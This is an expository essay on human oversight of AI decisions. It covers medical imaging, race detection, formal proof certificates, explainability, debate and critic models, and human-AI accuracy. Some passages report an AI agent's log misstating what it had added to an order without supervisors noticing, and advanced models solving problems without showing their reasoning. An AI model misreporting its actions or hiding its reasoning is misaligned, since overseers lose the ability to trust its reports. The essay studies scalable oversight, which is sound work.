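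Microsoft has since tried to address the testing problem. Its diagnostic system has one language model play five doctors, one of whom challenges the others' reasoning while another tracks the cost of tests. On 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right about 83 percent of the time, while doctors who could look things up were right about 36 percent of the time, according to 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The doctors were generalists (Revell, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, 2026), and a hospital would send many such cases to a specialist. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) adds that the evaluation took place in a controlled simulation.

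One case illustrates the kind of superiority involved. A patient with weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and lost teeth had been falling for months. GPT-5 working alone focused on nerve disease and ordered one test after another. Microsoft's system connected the gum and tooth problems with an old stomach operation and a diet almost without fruit, asked for a vitamin C test, and diagnosed scurvy. Many doctors might have missed this diagnosis, but any doctor can follow it once she has seen it, and the blood test shows whether it is right.

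### Detection: race in an X-ray

Radiologists can't confirm a model's prediction of a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained ordinary image-recognition models to predict patients' self-reported race. Most radiologists had assumed that X-rays don't show race at all. The team used nine datasets. The three largest, from Boston, Stanford and Emory University in Atlanta, held about 680,000 chest X-rays from about 209,000 patients. The others contained chest CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of hands and necks.

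They measured accuracy by the area under the curve, or AUC. For Black patients, this is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen Black patient a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who is not Black. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The models reached 0.94 to 0.99 on chest X-rays from the hospitals that supplied the training data. They reached 0.96 to 0.98 on X-rays from the other hospitals, so they were not just relying on patterns specific to one radiology department. Accuracy was around 0.9 for hands and necks, 0.87 to 0.96 for CT scans, and 0.81 for mammograms.

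Gichoya and colleagues then looked for an ordinary explanation, such as differences in weight or in how common certain diseases are. If the models were relying on these differences, a model given that information and no image should do nearly as well.

| What the model received | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52 to 0.61 |
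| Age, sex, diagnoses and build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| The chest X-ray | 0.94 to 0.99 |

Bone density was another possible explanation, because it differs on average between Black and white Americans. The researchers clipped the brightest parts of the images, where bone appears, and the AUC stayed at 0.94 or above. It was also 0.94 among patients whose X-rays showed no disease. Models trained on images from a single machine or a single hospital did about as well as the rest. However, a model trained on data in which disease was equally common in each group reached only 0.75, which is well above chance but suggests that disease may contribute more than the other tests imply. A smaller study by another group, using 1,296 X-rays, had found an AUC of only 0.66, and Gichoya and colleagues could not get access to those images to find out why.

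The researchers also degraded the images to see when the models would lose the ability. Reducing an X-ray to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95. The models still did better than chance at 4 by 4 pixels, when a person would see only a patch of grey squares. Visual noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring to between 0.64 and 0.72. In most cases the models did almost as well with a ninth of the picture as with the whole. They also performed well on images filtered to remove broad shapes and keep only fine texture, even though the radiologists on the team could not recognise these images as X-rays.

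*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested radiologists on the task, which the 2022 study had not done. Three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience of chest imaging, looked at 480 chest X-rays and named each patient's sex, age group and race. They did fairly well on sex, much worse on age, and barely better than chance on race. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the internal features of a model that had learned to read X-rays without race labels, and it reached an AUC of 0.78 for Black patients. Three people are a small sample, and they had no chance to practise, whereas Gichoya's models had learned from tens of thousands of labelled examples. The evidence supports the claim that radiologists do not see race in X-rays, but it is weaker on whether they could learn to.

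### Why a clinician cannot notice

Suppose a model marks a Black patient's X-ray as healthy when there is fluid around the lung. A radiologist who reads the image herself may see the fluid and correct the error, but she can't see why the model made it. If the model gives lower disease scores to images with the texture it associates with Black patients, she can't tell this from an ordinary miss by looking at the image. She might suspect bias if she knows the patient's race, but she can't confirm it from the image. A heat map of the areas the model relied on wouldn't help much, since Gichoya and colleagues found no region that consistently carried information about race.

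A radiologist is also unlikely to discover from experience that a model misses disease more often in one racial group. Suppose it misses disease in 10 percent of sick white patients and 20 percent of sick Black patients. If she rechecks 50 sick patients from each group, she will find about five misses in one and ten in the other, a difference that chance can easily produce. With 1,000 from each group, the misses would number about 100 and 200, and the difference would be clear. No single radiologist keeps such a tally, but the people who oversee the whole system can, provided that the hospital records race and later establishes who was really ill. Removing race from the patient's file would not stop a model from inferring it from the X-ray.

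A model that can detect a patient's race does not necessarily use it to find disease. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models to find disease in chest X-rays and tested how well race, sex and age could be predicted from each model's internal features. They compared this with the model's fairness gap, the difference between groups in how often it missed disease. Models whose features revealed more about demographics generally had larger gaps. The correlation was 0.71 for race and fluid around the lungs, and about 0.8 for several other combinations of demographic trait and disease, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Some gaps between age groups reached 30 percentage points.

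A correlation alone can't prove that the models took demographic shortcuts, but the team's attempts to correct the models make that explanation more likely. Methods that removed demographic information from the features also narrowed the gaps, with little loss of accuracy at the hospital that had supplied the training data. The corrections were unreliable at other hospitals. In five of 16 combinations of disease and patient group, models that were fairer at the first hospital tended to be less fair at the others. For use at other hospitals, choosing the model with the least demographic information in its features worked better than choosing the one with the smallest gap at the first hospital.

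Hospitals commonly buy models trained by others. Trafton's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* reports that by May 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration had approved 882 medical devices that use AI, 671 of them for radiology. The agency did not require tests at outside hospitals. One proposed remedy is to alter the training images. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that this makes race harder for a model to detect and improves fairness, though the later *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance* still treats demographic shortcuts as a weakness of X-ray models.

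Radiologists have biases too, so a model's biases should be compared with theirs. In the 2025 radiologist study, the model matched or beat the radiologists at finding three conditions on 666 X-rays that both had read, so a hospital that looked only at average accuracy would have preferred the model. But the model's performance varied considerably more between groups of patients than the radiologists' did.

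### What was in the heart scans

A study of UK Biobank heart scans suggests that race information can come from a more ordinary source, the parts of the image outside the heart. Lee and colleagues matched 218 Black and 218 white participants by age and sex and trained a model to tell the groups apart, which it did with 96 percent accuracy. When the researchers cropped the images tightly around the heart, accuracy fell to 55 percent, close to chance. When they blurred only the heart, it was still 91 percent.

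The model drew almost no information from the heart itself. Maps of the areas that influenced it most highlighted the heart in only 6 percent of test images, other parts of the body, such as the fat under the skin, in 42 percent, and image artefacts in 50 percent. These artefacts are faint echoes and distortions that arise when the scanner's magnetic field interacts with tissue. The Black participants had a somewhat higher average body-mass index, which may account for some of the influence of fat.

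Anyone who looks at the scan can see fat under the skin, but a cardiologist ignores it because it has nothing to do with her question. The artefacts became visible only after the researchers had adjusted the images for training. Lee (2025), in *AI can guess racial categories from heart scans*, compares this with a hospital that uses one scanner for severe COVID-19 patients and another for mild cases. A model could learn to recognise the scanner instead of the disease. In both cases people could detect the signal if told to look for it, but they miss it because they don't expect the model to use it.

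After researchers found the source, Lee and colleagues trained the outlining software on cropped images, which reduced but did not eliminate the difference in outline quality between Black and white participants. Researchers have no similar fix for the chest X-ray results so far, because the information seems to be spread through the whole image.

### Whether "cannot" is permanent

The heart scans suggest that people can't detect some things because they haven't yet learned to look for them. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) developed a way to find these things. They first train a model to make a prediction from an image, then train a second model to alter the image one feature at a time. A panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists examines the features that change the first model's prediction and suggests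 what they mean. The panel can see, for instance, a blood vessel grow darker as the prediction changes.

The team, mostly at Google, applied this to eight predictions from chest X-rays and photographs of the eye, including race from X-rays. Some of the features were medically familiar. Others were new and plausible, such as differences between men's and women's retinas that eye doctors had not known about. Some were not medical at all, such as eye make-up, which one model associated with a patient's level of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The panel's explanations are hypotheses, and an expert who has been shown a feature may still be unable to use it.

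AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, became stronger than any human player by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues searched its internal workings for patterns that guided its moves but were missing from human games. They kept the patterns that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters then tried positions that illustrated these patterns, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried new positions of the same kind. All four did better on the new positions.

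Four players is a small sample, and practice alone may explain some of the improvement. The researchers had also picked patterns that were teachable. Chess has another advantage over X-rays, because the program's better results in play are good evidence that its moves are worth learning. Still, the experiment is evidence against the idea that people can never learn what a machine finds by itself. It fits the more modest view that experts with the time and a way to practise can learn some machine knowledge, but that an unknown amount cannot be passed on.

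This is little help to an official with a queue of files. A grandmaster can spend hours studying one idea, but a reviewer has to apply it in three minutes. Developers will also replace many models before anyone has worked out what people could learn from them. For oversight, a task should count as one people cannot do if they cannot do it with the time and training the job provides.

### Which claims hold for which decisions

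When a written rule determines the correct answer and the facts are on file, as with Cigna's list or an income limit for a benefit, the evidence shows only that the system is faster than a person. An official could reach the same answer, and if she and the system disagree, one of them has made a mistake that a third person could find.

It is less clear whether AI is better than people at forecasts about people. Algorithms probably rank defendants better than judges do when everyone agrees on the outcome to predict, and people are especially poor at judging rare events without feedback. This is far from showing that algorithms are generally better at deciding who deserves bail or support. Even the best models in the Fragile Families Challenge got a great deal wrong about hardship and eviction, and an official who has spoken to the applicant may know something that is not in the records. Her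 knowledge deserves more weight in these cases than it would against a system that was nearly always right.

Diagnosis from written records is the clearest example of AI being more accurate than people. A hospital would have trouble defending a rule that the doctor's first guess always overrides the model's, but the evidence doesn't justify letting the model treat patients alone.

The best evidence that AI can detect things people cannot comes from medical images. A scoring system that uses forms and payroll data can also rely on proxies, such as a postcode for ethnicity, but an analyst can list its inputs and test them one by one. When the official cannot follow such a system, the reason is often simply that it has hundreds of inputs. The recidivism and Fragile Families results suggest that the agency should first check whether it needs that many. If a formula with four inputs predicts almost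 as well as one with 300, the agency can use the shorter one, and the official can calculate the score herself.

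## When a person can check what they could not compute

An official who can calculate a four-input score herself faces no computational gap. If a calculation is too long for her to do, she may still be able to check the answer, because checking an answer sometimes takes far less work than finding it.

### Finding 83 and 97

Suppose someone has to find two whole numbers, both greater than 1, that multiply to 8,051. She can divide 8,051 by each prime number in turn, starting with 2, 3 and 5, and will succeed on the twenty-third attempt, with 83. If a friend tells her that the answer is 83 and 97, she can confirm it with one multiplication, since 83 times 97 is 8,300 minus 249, or 8,051.

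The difference grows quickly with the size of the number. RSA-896 is a 270-digit (896-bit) number from a series that a security company published to test how hard factoring is. Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored it on 19 September 2026 with the company's AI, Claude. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that he used idle graphics processors and that this was the second factoring record in 16 days. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which implies about 1,100 processors running at once.

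In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) announces the factorization in one sentence, then gives the number and its two 135-digit factors. Multiplying the factors by hand would take 18,225 single-digit multiplications, or about five hours at one a second, plus the time to add up the results. A laptop does it in far less than a thousandth of a second. The post doesn't explain how Weis and Claude found the factors, but readers don't need to know that to check them. They can check the last digit in their heads. Both factors end in 9, so their product must end in 1, as RSA-896 does.

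A certificate is extra information that lets someone confirm an answer with far less work than it took to find. Computer scientists use certificates to define a class of yes-or-no questions called NP. A question is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in a reasonable time, meaning one that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. "Does 8,051 have a factor between 2 and 90?" is in NP, and its certificate is 83, since 83 × 97 = 8,051. "Can these thirty officials cover next month's shifts within their contracts?" is also in NP, and its certificate is a roster that works.

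The definition guarantees a quick check only when the answer is "yes". If software reports that no roster works, the manager may have no quick way to confirm it. The benefits official can face the same problem. One payslip above the income limit may prove that an applicant doesn't qualify, but to confirm that she has no other income, someone has to search everywhere it might be.

Nobody has proved that, for any question in NP, finding an answer is much harder than checking one. Whether it ever is remains the P versus NP problem, which was still open on 5 December 2026, as Eisele notes, although a research version of Claude had settled a related algebraic problem in November. Someone may yet discover a fast way to factor large numbers on ordinary computers, but checking the factors would be just as easy for the reviewer as before.

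### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. If it is true, all of the function's zeros, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line in the complex plane. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. He posted a four-page note but no paper, as Maier explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical arguments.

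At five seconds a line, a person would need about 23,600 hours to read it, or 12 years of full-time work, and would forget most of the beginning before reaching the end.

Lean makes this unnecessary by breaking an argument down until each step is an application of a basic rule of logic. Confirming such a step takes no insight, so a small program can do it. Lean's users call this program the kernel, and Lean accepts no proof that the kernel has not checked, as Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche*. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also ran checkers that other programmers had written separately. One accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another in three and a quarter minutes on 64 (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

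Until recently, such certificates took so much work that mathematicians rarely made them. A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 years and ran to about 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days, at 13 million lines. The figures for both proofs come from *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Machines can therefore put arguments that are too long for anyone to read into a form that a computer can check.

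### What people still have to confirm

The kernel establishes that the code proves a certain formal statement, but people have to make sure that this statement is the one they care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem is that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. Someone might write this in Lean for all "natural numbers" and forget that these include 0 there. The statement is then false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, though it would not accept a proof of it.

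For the Riemann hypothesis this check is short. The formal statement takes one line: if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is one half. The line was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had vetted it. Volunteers copied it into a separate file and used two programs to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the statement and the proof as correct.

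Other statements take much more reading. A company called Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra whose proof is famously long. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and by mid-November the Xena post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. In around 38 of those, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only the words "checked in Lean" might easily have assumed so.

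People also have to trust the checker. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it even though it was invalid. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel had failed to check one part of an unusual kind of definition. A week-old copy of the main independent checker also accepted the disproof, because of an unrelated bug that its developers had already fixed in the current version. De Moura had a repair ready an hour after someone reported the fault. He argues that independent checkers still work, since the false proof passed both checkers only because each had a different bug.

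The developers' longer-term answer was to prove properties of the checkers themselves. Under Breitner's close supervision, Claude wrote con-leche, a checker that now comes with Lean, and a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) lists what could still go wrong: the set theory that the proof assumes might be inconsistent, or the software that turns the checker into a running program might have a bug. A second version in another programming language guards against such a bug. Volunteers ran both versions on the Riemann proof, along with Lean's own kernel and several checkers by other people, so an error would now have to get past all of them.

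The person responsible still has to trust machines, but she doesn't have to trust Claude. She can put her effort into checking one line of mathematics and a few small programs, which many other people have examined for their own reasons.

### True but not yet understood

A certificate shows that a result is true but may not explain why. The Lean and Mathlib communities have full confidence in the Riemann proof, yet they ended their statement by looking forward to the work of explaining its ideas.

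An explanation that comes with a formal proof can also differ from it. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examined OpenAI's announced proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. They found that the argument OpenAI published in English does not correspond to the version it published in Lean. An AI system that has to produce code Lean's kernel accepts can change the argument along the way. The Lean code can then prove the theorem while the English text that people read to understand the proof remains unchecked.

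The organisers of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, write in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI makes it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding them. So for the 2027 meeting they limited each author to five papers and required a video for every submission, in which an author, visible on screen, has to present the ideas in 20 to 30 minutes. AI may help with the slides but may not give the talk. The two previous meetings drew about 800 papers each. Even with the limit, the public list for 2027 shows 1,665 STOC papers.

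STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allows reviewers to reject a paper because of a poor talk, without considering its technical merits. A paper with a correct and important theorem could be rejected this way. The organisers accept this risk because a conference is also a place to learn, and a speaker who can't answer basic questions teaches the audience little. Reviewers may also use AI to check proofs, provided it supports their judgment and doesn't replace it.

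The benefits official needs both kinds of knowledge because she has to stop wrong refusals and explain the rest. An applicant who is told only that a reliable program confirmed the refusal doesn't know which fact to dispute. An agency could copy the conference and ask its reviewers to explain a few refusals aloud, to find out whether they understand what they sign.

### Why a risk score has no certificate

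Suppose the system estimates that an applicant is 70 percent likely to be ineligible. No extra document would let the official confirm that figure. If payroll records later show that the applicant did qualify, the estimate may still have been right, because it implies that 30 of every 100 such applicants qualify. For many decisions, no one ever learns the outcome. A bank that turns away a borrower, for example, cannot find out whether that person would have repaid the loan.

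The agency can check scores in bulk. Of 1,000 applicants with a score of 70 percent, about 700 should turn out to be ineligible, and if only 500 do, the scores are too high. Like the error rate from a sample, this is evidence about the system, but the official can't use it to tell whether a particular applicant is eligible.

Even if every score were accurate, the agency would still have to decide how many wrong refusals to accept, and no certificate could settle that value judgment.

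In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and six colleagues proposed that an agency use cryptography to commit to a decision rule in advance, so that it could not secretly change the rule later. With each decision, the agency would publish a mathematical proof that it had applied that rule to that person's data. Anyone could check the proof, even if the rule and the data stayed confidential. This would expose an agency that applied a different rule to some people. It would not help an applicant if the rule itself was bad, since the proof would only confirm that the agency had applied it correctly.

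Agencies can also ask the system for evidence that an official can check. A system that searches ten million payroll records can give the official the two payslips that put an applicant over the income limit. She can then check the name, dates and amounts in a minute or two, however many records the system searched. Doctors could similarly check the scurvy diagnosis by Microsoft's system with one blood test. This approach works for refusals based on a definite fact, but not for those based on an applicant's resemblance to people who turned out to be ineligible.

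### Explanations as a substitute

When a decision has no certificate, agencies often explain how the model reached it. Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas argue in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018) that this solves only the problem of inscrutability, where a model is too complicated for a person to take in. It doesn't solve the problem of nonintuitiveness, where a person can follow the model's rule but can't see why the facts it uses should matter.

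Suppose the benefits system adds points to the risk score when someone submits the form after midnight. The official can understand this rule completely and still not know whether it picks up fraud, night shifts or a coincidence in old data, so she can't tell whether refusing someone because of it is fair. A more detailed description of the model wouldn't help her. Selbst and Barocas want developers to document how they built a model and the reasons for their choices, so that others can judge whether those choices were justified. They also warn against relying too much on intuition. Machine learning is useful partly because it finds relationships that nobody expected, and a relationship that seems plausible may still be false.

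Explanations can also require a lot of computation. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Pablo Barceló and three colleagues worked out how the computation needed to answer four questions about a decision grows with the size of the model, for models whose inputs are all yes-or-no facts.

| Question about one decision | Weighted sum | Decision tree | Neural network with several layers |
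|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change to the facts that would reverse it? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Do these particular facts settle it, whatever the others are? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of facts that settles it? | Fast | Hard | Harder still |
| How many ways of filling in the other facts give the same result? | Hard | Fast | Hard |

"Hard" means that no known method is fast for every model of that type, and most computer scientists think no such method exists. The results support the common view that neural networks are harder to explain than the two simpler models, but which of those two is easier to explain depends on the question.

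For example, suppose a weighted sum refuses anyone with 10 points or more, and facts can only add points. An applicant has 6 points for a gap in employment, 5 for a recent move, 2 for having had several employers and 1 for having no phone number. By adding the largest numbers first, the official can see that the gap and the move are enough for a refusal, because together they make 11. With a neural network and 300 yes-or-no inputs, confirming that the same two facts are enough could mean trying every combination of the other 298. So an applicant who hears that the system refused her "because of" two facts may get what looks like a certificate but can't be checked. A claim that she would have been accepted had she not moved is easier to check, because someone can change that one input and run the model again.

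These are worst cases, and real networks may be easier to analyse. The study also leaves open whether people do better once they have the explanation.

Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and four colleagues tested that with 3,800 participants in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021). Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two facts about each apartment or eight. Some saw how much weight the model gave each fact, while others saw only its prediction. Those who saw the two-fact model's weights were better at guessing its predictions, so in one sense they understood it, but they did not follow its advice more closely.

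The researchers also included a few apartments for which the model was badly wrong, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see the model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting these errors than those who couldn't, probably because the extra numbers distracted them from what was strange about the apartments. The participants were members of the public, and an experienced estate agent might have noticed the errors anyway. But an official with a few minutes per file can also give each one little attention.

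A record of an AI agent's actions is another kind of explanation, and people have similar trouble with it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of people supervising an agent that uses a web browser. One participant believed the agent's log when it listed three items added to a restaurant order, although only two were in the basket. The researchers then designed a display that set out what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Some participants who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

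With so few participants, the studies could have missed a moderate improvement. Records of a model's reasoning may also become less informative. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning.

### Models short enough to follow

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that agencies should use simple models instead of trying to explain complicated ones. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), she points out that an explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Nobody would need the original if the imitation always agreed with it. But if the two disagree in one case out of ten, then one explanation in ten is wrong, and the person reading them cannot tell which.

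Her best-known example uses the same Florida records as the dispute over COMPAS. The whole model predicts a new arrest within two years for three groups:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
- anyone with more than three previous offences.

The rule is about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant can check in seconds whether the court has applied it correctly. If the record shows four offences when he committed three, he knows the mistake matters. He can also see that the rule treats young men differently from young women, and object. With COMPAS, his lawyer might need a court order and a statistician to do the same.

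Critics can reply that simple models sometimes predict less well, so making decisions that everyone can follow can mean getting more of them wrong. The loss is often small for forecasts based on a few dozen facts in a file, as the Fragile Families Challenge suggested. Rudin's advice suits benefits decisions much better than reading X-rays, because nobody has a short rule for what a diseased lung looks like in an image.

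Participants in the apartment experiment missed the errors of a simple model even though they could see how it worked. This doesn't necessarily count against her, because they were looking at one case after another, as a reviewer does. A short model is more useful to people who can study it before the agency adopts it, and to an applicant, who has only one case and every reason to examine it. It helps the official mainly when somebody disputes a decision, because the official can then work through the rule with the applicant.

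### Using AI to help the reviewer

When a task requires a complicated model, another AI system might help the person check it. *AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposes that two models argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge who knows less than either of them, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose.

Debate between two models could extend what a person can check, as chess illustrates. Suppose a model claims that White can force a win from some position. A certificate for that claim would have to contain a reply to every possible defence, which could run to more moves than anyone could read. In a debate, an opposing model plays the best defence it can find, the first model replies, and they continue to the end of the game. The judge only has to check who won that one game. Irving and colleagues showed that,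 if both sides play perfectly, a judge who can check only simple steps can settle every question in a class called PSPACE, which includes all of NP and, most computer scientists believe, much more.

Real debaters don't play perfectly, so we need experiments to find out how well debate works. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a story that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent without any help. The software marked which quotations appeared in the story, which gave judges some reliable evidence. Zachary Kenton and colleagues got weaker results in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), which used AI judges. Debate clearly helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked,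 but when everyone had the same information, it sometimes did no better than letting the judge answer alone. The benefits official is closer to the second situation, because she has the file but lacks the ability to weigh it.

A simpler arrangement is to have one model criticise another's work. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes a model that OpenAI trained to find mistakes in code. The model caught more bugs than the people OpenAI paid to review code, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People who worked with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones. Programmers have an advantage in checking these reports, because they can run the code.

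*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026) tested combining people and AI on a wider range of tasks. The researchers put 1,886 questions on general knowledge, long texts, science and spotting deception to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and to more than 420 people recruited online. Excluding one set that was too easy for it, the model was right on 69 percent of the test questions, and the majority answer among the people was right on 50 percent. On 8.9 percent of the questions, the people were right and the model was wrong. Sending exactly those questions to people would have raised accuracy to about 78 percent. But the researchers had to go by how confident the model and the people were, and the combination scored 69.3 percent, only 0.4 points better than the model alone. On the deception tasks, the model's confidence did not indicate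 whether it was right.

Xu and colleagues then took the questions on which the model was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, slightly above the model's 37.7.

| Questions on which the model was | Change in people's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Right | +17.4 percentage points |
| Wrong | +5.3 percentage points (not statistically significant) |

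The researchers attribute the difference to people relying too much on the model. That is probably part of the explanation, since participants tended to favor the first suggestion even when the second was right. But the model may also have made its mistakes on harder questions, and when both suggestions are wrong, adopting either one doesn't help. The test covered only 122 questions, too few to rule out a real gain of five points on the ones the model got wrong. The participants were not experts and the model was far from the strongest available, so a specialist with a better assistant might do much better. The pattern is still discouraging for oversight, because a reviewer's job is to catch the system's mistakes.

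The team also tried splitting each question into smaller ones and giving people only those on which the model had low confidence. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts, but it did not help detect deception. When the task was to judge whether an AI system in a conversation about gardening was behaving suspiciously, the model divided it into questions about gardening, so nobody was asked about the suspicious behaviour. On a set of graduate-level science questions, splitting lowered accuracy by 42 points.

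Suggestions worked best when they made checking easier, for instance by narrowing a long text to one idea the person could look up. An assistant for the benefits official could similarly point her to the payslip on page 14 of the file, which she can read herself, without recommending a refusal. But the assistant might leave out the letter on page 30 that explains the payslip, so the agency would need a second model, or the applicant, to look for evidence for the other side.

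## How often reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

A reviewer, with or without an assistant, improves accuracy only if she corrects more errors than she introduces. Suppose the benefits system is right in 95 of every 100 cases, and the official corrects 60 percent of its wrong decisions but also wrongly changes 5 percent of its right ones. For every 100 cases, she corrects 3 errors and introduces an average of 4.75, so accuracy falls from 95 percent to 93.25 percent.

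### Decisions fixed and decisions spoiled

Let *p* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors she corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs she wrongly changes. She improves accuracy only when

*p* × *d* > (1 − *p*) × *f*

With *d* at 60 percent and *f* at 5 percent, her effect depends on how good the system is.

| System right, per 100 cases | Fixed | Spoiled | Right after review |
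|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 12 | 4 | 88 |
| 90 | 6 | 4.5 | 91.5 |
| 95 | 3 | 4.75 | 93.25 |
| 99 | 0.6 | 4.95 | 94.65 |

The reviewer no longer improves accuracy once the system is right about 92 percent of the time. To avoid lowering the accuracy of a system that is right 99 percent of the time, she could wrongly change no more than one in 165 of its correct outputs.

These figures are for a yes-or-no decision, where overriding a wrong output always gives the right one. But a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one, so she may fix fewer errors than she catches.

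Suppose an official would decide 80 percent of cases correctly by herself, and the system decides 95 percent correctly. If she overrides the system whenever she disagrees with it, the final decisions are all hers, and 80 percent of them are right. To improve on the system, she has to know which of her disagreements to act on.

### What the experiments found

People are often bad at recognizing the machine's mistakes when the machine is better than they are. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. In more than 95 percent of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as the benefits official does.

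They expressed the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. If scores on a test have a typical spread of 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means the average score is 2.3 points lower.

| People with AI, compared with | *g* |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever was better alone, all experiments | −0.23 |
| Whichever was better alone, where that was the people | +0.46 |
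| Whichever was better alone, where that was the AI | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI's help, but when the AI was more accurate than they were, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone. One of the studies used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for three tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds. In the hotel review task, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and people with AI 69 percent. With photographs of birds, the AI was also right 73 percent of the time, but people were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgment.

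The losses came from tasks in which people chose among set options, where *g* was −0.27. In tasks that involved creating text or images, *g* was +0.19, but the gain was not statistically significant. The benchmark is also demanding, because an agency often doesn't know in advance whether its officials or its system will do better.

Most of those experiments predate current language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. The researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work.

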